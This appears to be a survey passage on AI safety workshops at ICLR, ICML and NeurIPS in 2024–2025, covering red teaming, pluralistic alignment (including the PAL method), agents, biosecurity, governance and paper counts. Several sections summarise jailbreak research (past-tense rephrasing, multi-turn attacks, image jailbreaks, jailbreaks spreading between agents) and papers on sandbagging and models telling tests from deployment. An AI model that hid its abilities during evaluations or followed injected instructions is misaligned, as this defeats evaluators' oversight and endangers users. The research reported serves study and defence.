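ICLR's two general workshops ran at the same time on 11 May, in different rooms in Vienna. Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models was the more practical of the two. Its call in ICLR (2024) lists eleven topics, including privacy leaks, copyright, plagiarism, toxic speech, false statements, and several kinds of attacks and defences. Many are problems that a company's security or legal department would recognize. The list does not include alignment or risks from future systems. In the conference programme (ICLR, *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models*), the organizers gave their aim as more secure, transparent and ethically grounded models.

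The organizers asked for four-page papers and moved the deadline back a week, partly because of the Lunar New Year. The announced speakers were Bo Li, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Cho-Jui Hsieh, Robin Jia, Graham Neubig and Chaowei Xiao. Xiao was also an organizer, a combination the NeurIPS chairs had ruled out for NeurIPS workshops the year before.

The other ICLR workshop, Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models, was broader. ICLR's *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2024) describes the organizers' concerns about reliability, transparency and ethics in models that people were starting to use for everyday information and for decisions in medicine and finance. According to ICLR's *Invited Talk 4* (2024) and ICLR's *AISI* (2024), the speakers included Mor Geva, who studies how language models work internally, and Alexandra Souly, who spoke on the AI Safety Institute, which the British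 government had founded to test advanced models. Government testers were still fairly new as speakers at machine-learning conferences.

Next Generation of AI Safety, at ICML in July, was the most forward-looking of the year. Its organizers wanted to prepare for trouble before it arrived. They built the call around five trends, which they described in ICML's programme:

- **Agents** might act in ways nobody intended, or an adversary might exploit them.
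- **Multimodal models** raise questions of inappropriate content, privacy, bias and misinformation.
- **Personalized interaction** covers chatbots that people use socially. They may leak private details or become echo chambers, and the organizers asked how to balance a tailored experience with the user's safety.
- **Sensitive applications** are uses in law, medicine and mental health, where people may rely too heavily on a system that then makes a catastrophic error.
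- **Dangerous capabilities** include knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The organizers focused more on developers than the SoLaR team did. They wanted work that would "practically aid development", and said content moderation, synthetic data and training methods needed new techniques. They acknowledged that safety can reduce efficiency. A stricter filter, for example, may slow a product down or block harmless requests.

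The organizers planned four 45-minute invited talks, two half-hour sessions for selected papers and two hour-long poster sessions (ICML, 2024). ICML's *Invited Talk* (2024) lists Joelle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta, as one of the speakers. The submission site opened only eight days before the deadline, so most authors must have had a paper nearly ready. The workshop's list of trends has held up well, and one of them, agents, had its own NeurIPS safety workshop by December.

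Safe Generative AI met in Vancouver the day after SoLaR. Its organizers, who included Bengio, claimed in NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* that there had been no workshop on the topic in the past two years. This holds only under a very narrow definition of the topic, because the ICML workshop had covered text, images and video that July, and SoLaR had met a year earlier. The organizers did have a wider range of models in mind than SoLaR covered, including image generators and models for scientific discovery, and they may have written the passage before the ICML workshop took place.

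Among the general workshops, the Safe Generative AI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024 had the organizers who stated the largest fears. *Safe Generative AI Workshop* (2024) opens by saying that many researchers believe advanced AI could endanger human society, especially if it becomes smarter than people. Most of the ten topics in the workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) were more immediate, such as biased content, privacy, adversarial attacks and overconfident models. Safe exploration in scientific discovery was an unusual addition. Papers could be four to eight pages long, and authors learned the decision a week after the deadline.

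Bengio gave forty minutes of opening remarks, followed by forty-minute talks from Max Tegmark, Chelsea Finn and Dawn Song. There was no panel. After lunch, authors gave nine ten-minute talks, and a two-hour poster session filled the rest of the day. Three of the nine talks were about guardrails, which are separate filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. Another was about whether a model that has learned to refuse a harmful question will still refuse it in the past tense. "How did people make bombs?" requests much the same information as "How do I make a bomb?", but a model may answer it as a question about history. Another subject was whether models judge the same sentence differently as hate speech depending on the speaker's ethnicity.

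The posters covered a wider range of topics than those at any other workshop in this section, including watermarks for images, artificial faces for training face-recognition systems, heart-scan reports, and how many pictures by an artist a model needs before it can imitate the artist's style. "Safety" at this workshop could mean almost any problem with a generative model.

### The general workshops of 2025

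According to ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (2025), the workshop of that name was a response to language models turning from standalone tools into parts of applications that millions of people use, which creates new ways to betray users' trust. The subtitle, *From Guardrails to Explainability to Regulation*, gives the intended range, and the page lists eight topics, including truthfulness, fairness, unlearning and error correction. Three of the seven organizers worked at Adobe and the others at universities.

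Reza Shokri, Bengio, Shayne Longpre, Edoardo Debenedetti and Jonas Geiping each had forty minutes. The schedule also lists a panel of about half an hour, two poster sessions and two sessions for selected papers. The organizers had promised breakout discussions, but the schedule lists none.

ICLR's *Oral Presentations 1* (2025) and *Oral Presentations 2* (2025) list the eight selected papers. Some closely fitted the workshop's theme of trust. One described a practical attack on GGUF, a compressed format for models that people download and run on their own computers, and another proposed a model design that separates instructions from data, so that the model cannot mistake text in a document for a command. Others had little to do with trust, such as one on helping models understand the parts of words and one on measuring how complex a model's computation is as it reads. Perhaps the organizers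 put quality ahead of topic, or perhaps "trust" was too broad a theme to exclude any paper.

Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models came back at ICML in July 2025 with a mostly new team. Only three of its nine earlier organizers stayed among the twelve. Xinyu Yang, one of the new ones, opened the day, according to ICML's *Intro* (2025). The tone had changed too. In ICML's *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025), the organizers wrote of models advancing towards artificial general intelligence "or even superintelligence", and invited papers on aligning models whose abilities might exceed people's. They grouped the subject into four problems:

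- how to detect and measure unreliable behaviour, including with little human-labelled data
- where it comes from, for example training data or the objective a developer sets, and how to reduce it
- how to govern models, monitor them in real time and give theoretical guarantees about them
- how to keep them reliable as they gain new features, such as long written reasoning, and enter fields like healthcare and education

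Technical papers could run to nine pages and position papers to four. The organizers planned a day of eight half-hour invited talks, three short talks by authors, two poster sessions and an hour-long panel. Despite the mention of superintelligence, the announced speakers included Manish Raghavan and Richard Zemel, who have both worked on algorithmic fairness.

NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM)* (2025), held in Mexico City, was the closest to SoLaR in name and aims. Its organizers invited ethicists, policy-makers and "affected communities" as well as researchers, and welcomed papers from outside computer science. They gave "social good" more attention than most workshops did, asking for case studies in healthcare, education, welfare and the environment. However, they did not mention the divide between FATE and AI safety, or plan a panel where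 researchers from both sides could debate.

The workshop ran from 1 p.m. to 8 p.m., with seven keynotes and nine selected papers. Bengio spoke on the safety and social impact of the most advanced models, Aylin Caliskan on fairness, Kush Varshney of IBM on responsible models in industry, and Denghui Zhang on the copyright problems of models that memorize their training text. Diyi Yang, who had opened the first SoLaR, spoke on socially aware models. The selected papers included a benchmark by Yujun Zhou and colleagues of how well language models handle safety risks in scientific laboratories. In another, Guoheng Sun and colleagues argued that companies selling access to language models should face audits, because customers pay for hidden operations they cannot check.

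## Which workshops took up a single safety problem?

From July 2024, some organizers built a whole day around one safety problem instead of taking papers on any harm a model might do. The main workshops of this kind up to the end of 2025 were:

| Problem | Workshop | Conference and date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful assumptions about human feedback | Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment | ICML, July 2024 and July 2025 |
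| Agents and models that handle images | Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA) | ICML, July 2024 |
| Finding failures by attack | Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Conflicting human values | Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Systems that act for people | Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Models that combine text, images and sound | Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
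| People and AI adapting to each other | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | ICLR, April 2025 |
| Bad or poisoned training data | DIG-BUGS | ICML, July 2025 |
| Technical tools for regulators | Technical AI Governance | ICML, July 2025 |
| Biological weapons | Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI | NeurIPS, December 2025 |
| Copying or altering models without permission | Lock-LLM | NeurIPS, December 2025 |

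Technical AI Governance is an adjacent workshop under the counting rule, and the others are core. The last two met in San Diego, which the 2025 count omits. NeurIPS therefore had at least three core workshops that year, including the one in Mexico City.

### Red teaming

According to NeurIPS (2024), the organizers of Red Teaming GenAI wanted to find security holes, harmful or discriminatory output, leaks of private data and breaches of copyright. They also worried that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to compare models, until a good score no longer means much. They asked for papers of four to nine pages and emphasized quantitative evaluation.

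Researchers in this field usually measure the attack success rate, the share of a list of harmful requests that a model ends up answering. The rate depends heavily on who is attacking and how long they keep at it. In one of the workshop's six short talks, Nathaniel Li and colleagues presented tests of defences that had held automated, single-message attacks to success rates below 10%. When people attacked the same defences over a whole conversation, they succeeded more than 70% of the time. The automated results, though accurate, would have been very misleading if published alone.

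Automated attacks are still attractive because they are cheap, but they can be repetitive. A program rewarded for each success tends to settle on the first trick that works. At least three posters in NeurIPS's *Red Teaming GenAI* workshop were about making automated attacks more varied.

About seven other posters dealt with what models memorize, a topic that fits the organizers' interest in privacy and copyright. In one of them, Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested unlearning by teaching a model facts about 200 invented authors and then trying to make it forget some of those authors. The model had no other source of information about them, so the researchers knew exactly what it should forget. None of the standard methods they tried worked well.

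In the more practical talks, a Microsoft team presented lessons from red teaming 100 generative AI products, Max Kaufmann discussed red teaming in government, and Jonas Geiping asked when attacks on language models matter. The organizers had planned to announce the results of a competition, but the final programme has no such session.

Outside the workshop, some researchers doubted that red teaming deserved the trust companies and regulators were placing in it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found no settled view of what the term means or what part red teaming should play in regulation. Hoda Heidari, a co-author, spoke about this work at the NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning. Her abstract also asked how to run red teaming so that its results are valid and people can act on them. This is difficult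 because, although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, an unsuccessful one may only mean that the red team was small, hurried or unimaginative.

### Whose preferences, and how far to trust them

Pluralistic Alignment was about the common practice of pooling many people's ratings into one preference. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* lists nine organizers, and its accepted authors included Ariel Procaccia, who works on voting and fair division, and the economist Glen Weyl. The later ICML edition, *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), sorts its topics by discipline. Its organizers ask machine-learning researchers how to train on ratings that disagree, social scientists how groups reach consensus, and policy researchers how democratic processes could shape an AI system's values. They also ask what to do when an AI system represents values that some cultural groups find offensive.

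#### How PAL works

*PAL*, a paper by Daiwei Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is an example of a technical answer. They had presented an earlier version, *Modeling the Plurality of Human Preferences via Ideal Points*, at ICML's human-feedback workshop in July 2024, and the *PAL* project page lists seven workshops that accepted the work in some form that year.

Developers usually collect preferences by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is:

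1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

If A and B have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen, and if A's reward is one point higher, A has about a 73% chance. The model assumes that everyone shares the same rewards, so if a third of people keep choosing B, it treats their choices as noise, although they may want something different.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) replaced the shared score with a distance. It used the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In this model, answers and people are points in the same space, and people tend to prefer whichever of two answers is closer to their own point. The larger the difference between the two distances, the more predictable the choice.

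A separate model for each person would need a great deal of data from everyone. Chen and colleagues avoided this by assuming that people are mixtures of a few typical cases, which they call prototypes. Training then has two parts:

1. Everyone's choices together determine the prototypes and the space itself, that is, which answers count as similar.
2. Each person's own choices determine a set of weights, one per prototype, which are never negative and add up to one. The person's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes.

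If summaries differ only in length, one prototype might be 200 words long and another 50. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then has an ideal length of 170 words, and someone with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 has an ideal length of 65. Given a 160-word summary and a 60-word one, the first person chooses the longer and the second the shorter, as the model predicts. In the real system, the points have many coordinates and nobody labels the prototypes. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the question, since the same person may want a short answer about the weather and a long one about a diagnosis.

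For a new person, the developer keeps the prototypes and the space fixed and learns only that person's weights, which takes very few answers when there are two prototypes.

#### What the PAL experiments found

By the time ICLR published the paper in 2025, the team had a strong result on summaries of Reddit posts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, used a version of the data in which the majority of users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. They compared PAL with DPO, a common way of tuning a model directly on people's choices, and with P-DPO, a personalized form of it. The figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly:

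| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one preference for all | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, individual profiles | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| PAL, two prototypes | 92.8 | 91.6 |

PAL did this with about 6.3 billion fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than P-DPO. Its 36-point lead on new people is less surprising given that PAL used ten answers from each new person to find their weights, whereas P-DPO gives every new person the same general profile. The comparison shows that a few answers are worth collecting and that PAL uses them efficiently.

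The larger weakness is that the researchers built the disagreement into the data themselves. Summary length is a matter of taste, and the difference between the two groups exactly matches PAL's assumptions. In another test, the researchers added colour filters to images so that two groups of simulated users would like different tints. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices there, compared with 75.4% for a single-preference model.

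On data with less disagreement, the advantage of several prototypes almost vanished. In the 2024 version of the paper, on another set of the Reddit summaries, PAL scored 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues blamed how such datasets are made. Companies and universities give raters strict rules, and the team behind the original Reddit summaries kept only raters who agreed with the researchers often enough. In Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between generated images, different users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one of them had rated, and on none in the test set. No method can learn differing values from data like that, so the scarcity of good data may matter more than the choice of model.

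PAL also does not settle which preferences a system should follow. It can serve each user separately, but a public service often has to give everyone the same answer. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) covers PAL among pluralist methods, then discusses a question those methods leave open, which is what aligning a system to "the people" means if people want different things.

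#### Models of Human Feedback

Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment dealt with an earlier step, the ratings themselves. Developers who train models on human feedback have to assume something about how a person's choices relate to what that person wants. The organizers doubted the assumptions that people are rational, that they all want the same thing, and that their feedback is unbiased (ICML, 2024). A tired rater may pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, and a flattered one may pick the answer that agrees with them. A model trained on those choices learns to be long-winded or to flatter.

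The organizers of ICML's *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* workshop wanted help from economics, behavioural psychology and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences by computer. The speakers were Procaccia, the economist Tracy Liu, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Lindner. The organizers expected preliminary work, so the call for papers told reviewers to lean towards accepting any paper without glaring technical flaws or ethical problems.

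The second edition, in July 2025, also covered feedback from AI systems. *ICML 2024 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* (Sikchi, 2024), the call for the 2024 workshop, listed three questions: how to model feedback, how to learn from diverse feedback and how to handle inaccurate models of it. Kleine Buening added a fourth in 2025, on learning from synthetic feedback. Companies were increasingly using one model to rate another's answers, which saves money but passes on the rater's mistakes.

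One of the 2025 talks addressed the shortage of varied data that had limited PAL. Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models, so asking people to choose between those answers cannot reveal much of the variety. The team built a new dataset from answers chosen to differ more. In another talk, Jenny Huang and colleagues showed that removing a handful of preferences can change which language model ranks first.

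Some papers at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* had little to do with values, covering images of skin disease, textures for 3D objects and the visibility of advertisements. Learning from preferences had become a general technique, and the workshop was open to papers that used it for any purpose.

#### Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment

Most alignment research studies how to fit an AI system to people. The fifteen organizers of ICLR's *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also wanted to study how people adapt to AI. People change how they write, work and decide once they use an AI system, and the system's next version learns from the changed behaviour. A doctor who works with a diagnostic model, for example, learns when to overrule it, and patients' outcomes depend on that skill as well as on the model's accuracy.

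The organizers asked for training methods that let a system keep up with changing values, for ways to evaluate such adjustments as they happen, and for work on the effects across different populations. They wanted specialists in human-computer interaction and social science as well as machine learning. The idea is harder to test experimentally than PAL's because researchers have to follow both people and a system over time. Few would call it alignment if people and the system agreed more only because people had lowered their expectations or deferred to a system that is often wrong.

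### Agents and models that see

The organizers of the ICML 2024 workshop *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA)* asked for work on attacks and defences, honesty, monitoring, unlearning, and ways to stop people from retraining a model for harmful ends. Multimodal models and agents can fail in new ways. For example, an agent can act on an instruction hidden in a picture.

They also ran a competition with two tracks, described in ICML's *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA) Challenges* (2024). The first track tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. Contestants could alter the image or the text slightly, keeping its similarity to the original above 0.9. They did better when the model gave more wrong answers to multiple-choice questions or more unsafe answers in a test of harmlessness. The similarity rule was important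 because a model's failure on an unrecognizable picture shows little about its weaknesses.

In the second track, contestants proposed research on trustworthy agents. The organizers argued in ICML's *Future Frontiers in Trustworthy Foundation Model Agents* (2024) that testing a model's answers is not enough for an agent. An agent's parts, such as one that plans and one that carries out the plan, can fail separately or together. An attack may also come from a web page or app the agent opens during a task. The organizers gave the example of a simulation of up to a million agents in which one jailbreak spread from agent to agent until it reached them all.

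Contestants had from 28 May to 16 June to write proposals of up to five pages. The judges wanted a clear motivation, a problem harder than a toy example and a feasible plan. Under the suggested format, benchmark proposals would include an estimate of how well a human expert would do and any reasons other researchers might not use the test. The five best proposals earned talks and prizes, and the organizers promised to help the best teams build what they had proposed.

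By December, NeurIPS had a workshop devoted to agents, *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*. Its six listed organizers included Dawn Song, who had also helped run the 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety. At the agents workshop, Tu Trinh and colleagues presented a paper on an agent that learns the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the agent may learn to run right and ignore the coin, a mistake that goes unnoticed until someone moves the coin.

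Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask a more capable supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask relied on the agent's own internal signals, it asked only after it had already gone wrong. In a game, that delay loses a few points, but an agent may not be able to undo a payment or a file deletion.

NeurIPS's *Workshop on Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models* mixed safety with ordinary model-building. One paper, by Hugo Laurençon and colleagues, is about building better models that handle text and images, but safety was prominent among the talks. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who also spoke at Red Teaming GenAI, tried to make images that would get any model to ignore its safety training. They tested more than 40 open models. An image tuned against one model, or against several together,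 worked on those models but almost never on others. This helps companies that keep their models private, because an attacker cannot easily develop an image on an open model and then use it against theirs. It does not protect open models, which anyone can attack directly.

Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues studied how the safety of answering a question can depend on the picture that comes with it. Tips for practising a dance are harmless if the photograph shows a studio and dangerous if it shows the edge of a cliff. They built a test of 1,820 pairs of questions and images, half with a safe setting and half with an unsafe one. A filter that reads only the text would pass every question, and they found that current models often missed the difference between the settings.

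### Regulation, biology and stolen models

The 2025 workshops on governance and misuse were closer to the concerns of governments. Technical AI governance is the work of building tools that let governments and others oversee AI. A law that requires audits does little if auditors have no reliable way to carry them out. The organizers of ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, who call the 2025 workshop the inaugural one, give evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples of such tools. *Technical Infrastructure for AI Oversight*, from co-organizer Lisa Soder's institute, interface, covers how to monitor what models can do, let outsiders audit them, find problematic training data and halt dangerous activity.

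At ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim presented data on 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. They found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, and that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% to 80%. Regulators can use figures like these to start working out who could train a dangerous model. Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contributed a paper on what governments would need to stop dangerous AI development if they decided to.

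In another paper at the workshop, Jord Nguyen and colleagues showed that a model's internal activity differs between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. This does not prove that the model behaves differently during tests, but it has the information it would need to do so, which is a concern for regulation that relies on testing.

The workshop Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI met in San Diego on 6 December 2025, according to Rogue Scholar's *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025). Generative models can now propose new proteins and DNA sequences, which speeds up the search for drugs but could also help someone design a toxin or a pathogen. The organizers wrote in NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) that most such tools have no built-in safeguards, and they asked for technical defences and benchmarks to predict risk.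 The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the bioengineer Russ Altman and Megan Blewett, who works in the biotechnology industry.

The six spotlight papers, each strictly limited to five minutes, covered both risks and defences. Those listed by NeurIPS include a benchmark of agents' biological skills, an attack on DNA models, and two defences that remove dangerous knowledge. One of the defences, *Deep Ignorance*, filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing material, far more than models that had learned the material and then gone through safety training. Filtering did not reduce their performance on other subjects. The models can still use dangerous text if someone gives it to them, so the method works best alongside other controls.

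Another spotlight was about models that deliberately avoid learning. Evaluators sometimes train a model on a hazardous subject to see how much it could do in the worst case. A model that never tries the right answers during this training earns no reward for them and appears harmless. The sandbagging paper at SoLaR raised the same worry, but here it applies to the training that evaluators use to check for hidden abilities.

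Lock-LLM met on the same day in the same city. The full title in NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025) describes models that are "Un-Distillate, Un-Finetunable, Un-Compressible, Un-Editable, and Un-Usable". In distillation, an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers and cheaply gets many of its abilities. Fine-tuning is further training, which can remove a model's refusals. Compression makes a model small enough for modest hardware, and editing changes particular facts in a model, for example to spread falsehoods. "Un-Usable" is a misleading name for the last group, which mostly covers watermarks and other ways to trace a model and prove who owns it.

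The organizers of NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM* workshop (2025) said they were worried about stolen intellectual property, disinformation and the loss of safety training. They planned eight keynotes and awards for two young researchers. In one paper on the programme, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much more dangerous an open model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. They found that this increase in danger is greater for larger models, which makes preventing the removal of safeguards more valuable as open models improve.

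Another paper, *OML* (Cheng, 2025), describes a way to give people open access to a model while its owner keeps control of how they use it. The idea first appeared in a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency. Owners and safety researchers want some of the same tools, but their interests can differ. A lock against fine-tuning would hinder a hospital adapting the model to its own records as much as someone trying to remove the model's refusals. A lock against compression mainly affects people who cannot afford large computers. The organizers listed unequal access among the topics they wanted papers on.

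### Problems new to the programme and problems left out

Red teaming of generative models, pluralistic alignment, technical governance, biosecurity and unauthorized use each had a first workshop at the three conferences in 2024 or 2025. A workshop on whether the assumptions behind learning from human preferences hold was also new, although the subject itself was not. The first workshop on agent safety is harder to date. The organizers of *Agents in the Wild*, at ICLR 2026, claimed to offer the first dedicated venue for the safety of agents working in the real world, but *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* had met sixteen months earlier, and TiFA had covered agents before that.

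Data problems also had their own workshops in 2025, including DIG-BUGS and related workshops on watermarking, unlearning and memorization. The memorization workshop's organizers complained in the ICML programme that separate fields were duplicating one another's work on the subject.

Judging by titles and descriptions, and setting aside the San Diego workshops other than the two above, no workshop in these three years was mainly about deception by AI systems. This is the most striking gap, because researchers presented work on sandbagging at SoLaR, on deception probes at an interpretability workshop and on oversight of deceptive reasoning at Red Teaming GenAI. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot check for themselves, also had no workshop of its own, though the TiFA organizers listed it as one topic among many.

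Two harms that were already familiar also had no workshop of their own. One was the use of models for cyberattacks, which the organizers of Next Generation of AI Safety had listed among dangerous capabilities. The other was the effect of companion chatbots on people who confide in them, including children, though NeurIPS accepted a workshop on child safety for 2026.

Researchers who wanted to discuss what happens to society after AI systems overtake people met outside the official workshop days. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organized an event on "post-AGI" civilization in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, four days before the ICML workshops began. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), a set of notes on the day, summarizes Joe Carlsmith's talk "Can goodness compete?" Carlsmith distinguished two disadvantages of building a well-behaved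 system. It may take longer or cost more to develop and run, and better research could reduce this disadvantage. Its values may also forbid it to do things that a less scrupulous rival would do, and better training cannot remove this one.

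## How many papers and people did they draw?

Organizers of safety workshops rarely published how many papers they received, and almost never how many people came. The accepted papers are mostly public. Seven core workshops from 2023 and 2024 have lists complete enough to count, and they accepted between about 30 and 171 papers each.

### Accepted papers

NeurIPS and ICML post a programme for each workshop, usually with the accepted papers. Some programmes give titles and authors. Others, such as ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety*, give only each paper's authors, and counts from these are minimums. None of the author-only lists includes a single-author paper, whereas NeurIPS lists three at SoLaR in 2024 and five at Safe Generative AI, so each author-only list probably misses a few.

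The first SoLaR is a similar case, with at least 53 accepted papers. The author list from NeurIPS has 51 entries, but it omits at least two papers that the workshop accepted. One is the study of lying in Llama-2. The other, listed in a fuller NeurIPS programme, is by Carson Ezell and Abraham Loeb, who argued that the United States may need a new agency to oversee general-purpose models after their release.

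The table also has three workshops outside the core group, for comparison. A dash means that no figure is public.

| Workshop | Held at | Submitted | Accepted | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLaR | NeurIPS 2023 | – | at least 53 | Counted from incomplete lists |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML 2024 | – | at least 76 | Counted from author lines |
| SoLaR, second edition | NeurIPS 2024 | – | 71 | Counted from full list |
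| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS 2024 | – | 171 | Counted from full list |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024 | – | at least 42 | Counted from author lines |
| Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS 2024 | – | 38 | Counted from full list |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | NeurIPS 2024 | – | at least 28 | Counted from author lines |
| Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications | ICLR 2025 | at least 121 | – | Inferred from paper numbers |
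| *Not core:* Evaluating Evaluations | NeurIPS 2024 | – | 29 | Counted from organizers' list |
| *Not core:* a workshop on evaluating language models | NeurIPS 2025 | 244 | 188 | Reported by organizers |
| *Not core:* TRUST-AI | ECAI 2025 | 60 | 45 | Reported by organizers |

The organizers of the Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models workshop told authors at both ICLR 2024 and ICML 2025 that submissions and reviews would stay private and only accepted papers would become public. ResponsibleFM had the same rule, according to NeurIPS. This spares authors a public rejection of work they may still want to submit elsewhere, but it also hides the acceptance rate.

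### Estimating submissions from paper numbers

Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications is the only core workshop whose number of submissions can be roughly estimated. The programme for its two sessions of talks (ICLR and ICLR) numbers the eight selected papers 12, 31, 38, 43, 44, 75, 87 and 121. If these are OpenReview numbers, which normally follow the order of submission, the workshop received at least 121 papers.

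Statisticians know this as the German tank problem, because Allied analysts in the Second World War used serial numbers on captured tanks to estimate how many Germany was building. If *m* is the largest number seen and *k* is how many numbers there are, the usual estimate of the total is:

*m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Here that is 121 + 121/8 − 1, or about 135. A total above about 175 would be surprising, since eight papers drawn at random would then have less than a 5% chance of all being numbered 121 or below. This is only a rough guide, because the organizers didn't choose their talks at random. They may also have numbered only the papers they accepted, in which case there were more submissions than this.

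Either way, the workshop seems to have drawn more than the average for its conference. Sui and colleagues put the expected total for ICLR 2025 at 3,685 submissions across 40 workshops, or about 92 each, based on the sum of the organizers' own forecasts. The forecasts probably include some very short papers, because ICLR required every workshop that year to support a "Tiny Papers" track.

### What an acceptance rate of three-quarters means

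The workshop on evaluating language models accepted 77% of its submissions. *TRUST-AI*, a 2025 workshop at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, accepted 75%, although its organizers might have been stricter because they published the short papers in formal proceedings. A much smaller series of workshops on AI safety accepted eight of 11 submissions in 2024. The main conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third.

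A workshop acceptance means that a few reviewers found the paper relevant and reasonably sound, but it isn't strong evidence that the paper is better than others on the same subject. Organizers generally intend this because they want many attendees with work to discuss, and rejected authors may not travel. The organizers of the human-feedback workshop told reviewers to lean towards accepting.

Some organizers also had very little time to select papers. The ResponsibleFM team set its paper deadline for 3 November 2025 and promised decisions on 7 November. The Safe Generative AI team planned to take a week, and it accepted 171 papers. At the three reviews per paper that the NeurIPS chairs had recommended in 2023, those papers alone would have needed 513 reviews that week. Other teams allowed longer, with 19 days for Next Generation of AI Safety and 27 for the second edition of Reliable and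 Responsible Foundation Models.

Talks are harder to get. The workshop on evaluating language models selected five of its 244 submissions (2%) for talks. Safe Generative AI selected nine of its 171 accepted papers (5%), and the second SoLaR selected six of 71 (8%). EvalEval's *Accepted Papers* (2024) lists 29 short papers, of which nine, nearly a third, were talks. A day has room for a limited number of ten-minute slots, however many papers arrive, so a talk may be much easier to get at a small workshop than at a large one.

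No core workshop in the table has a published acceptance rate, so the assumption that they were equally lenient is a guess. If they accepted three-quarters of submissions, the second SoLaR received about 95 papers and Safe Generative AI about 230. If they accepted 60%, the figures would be about 120 and 285.

### Did each workshop draw more papers?

SoLaR is the only core series with countable lists of accepted papers for two editions. It accepted at least 53 papers in 2023 and 71 in 2024. The 2023 list is incomplete, so the rise was about a third at most. The five new core workshops at NeurIPS in 2024 evidently did not leave SoLaR short of papers. However, these counts cover only accepted papers, and the organizers may have accepted a larger share of submissions in 2024. They had room for more papers because they lengthened the poster session from 90 minutes to two hours.

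The five NeurIPS workshops of 2024 whose papers could be counted accepted at least 350 in total. About 30 of these were repeats from another of the five, leaving roughly 320 different papers, about six times as many as SoLaR accepted in 2023. Shared papers therefore explain little of the rise, and the number of workshops explains much more. Apart from Safe Generative AI, the workshops accepted about 45 papers each on average, fewer than SoLaR in 2023 and not many more than the 35 at Safe ML in 2019.

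Some of the 320 papers would probably have gone to workshops on other subjects if the safety workshops had not existed, so the sixfold rise in papers at core workshops overstates the growth in safety research.

#### Why Safe Generative AI was so large

Safe Generative AI accepted nearly half of the papers at the five workshops, partly because its subject was so broad. Thirteen of its titles contain some form of the word "unlearn", almost half as many papers as the agents workshop accepted in total.

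The deadline probably helped too. Papers were due on 2 October 2024, within days of the deadline for ICLR 2025. The organizers said they welcomed papers under review at ICLR and accepted ICLR's template as well as NeurIPS's. An author who had just finished an ICLR submission of eight pages or fewer could send the same file to the workshop with almost no extra work. If the paper got in, the author could present it in December, before ICLR announced its decisions. As a result, many workshop papers are main-conference submissions rather than additional research.

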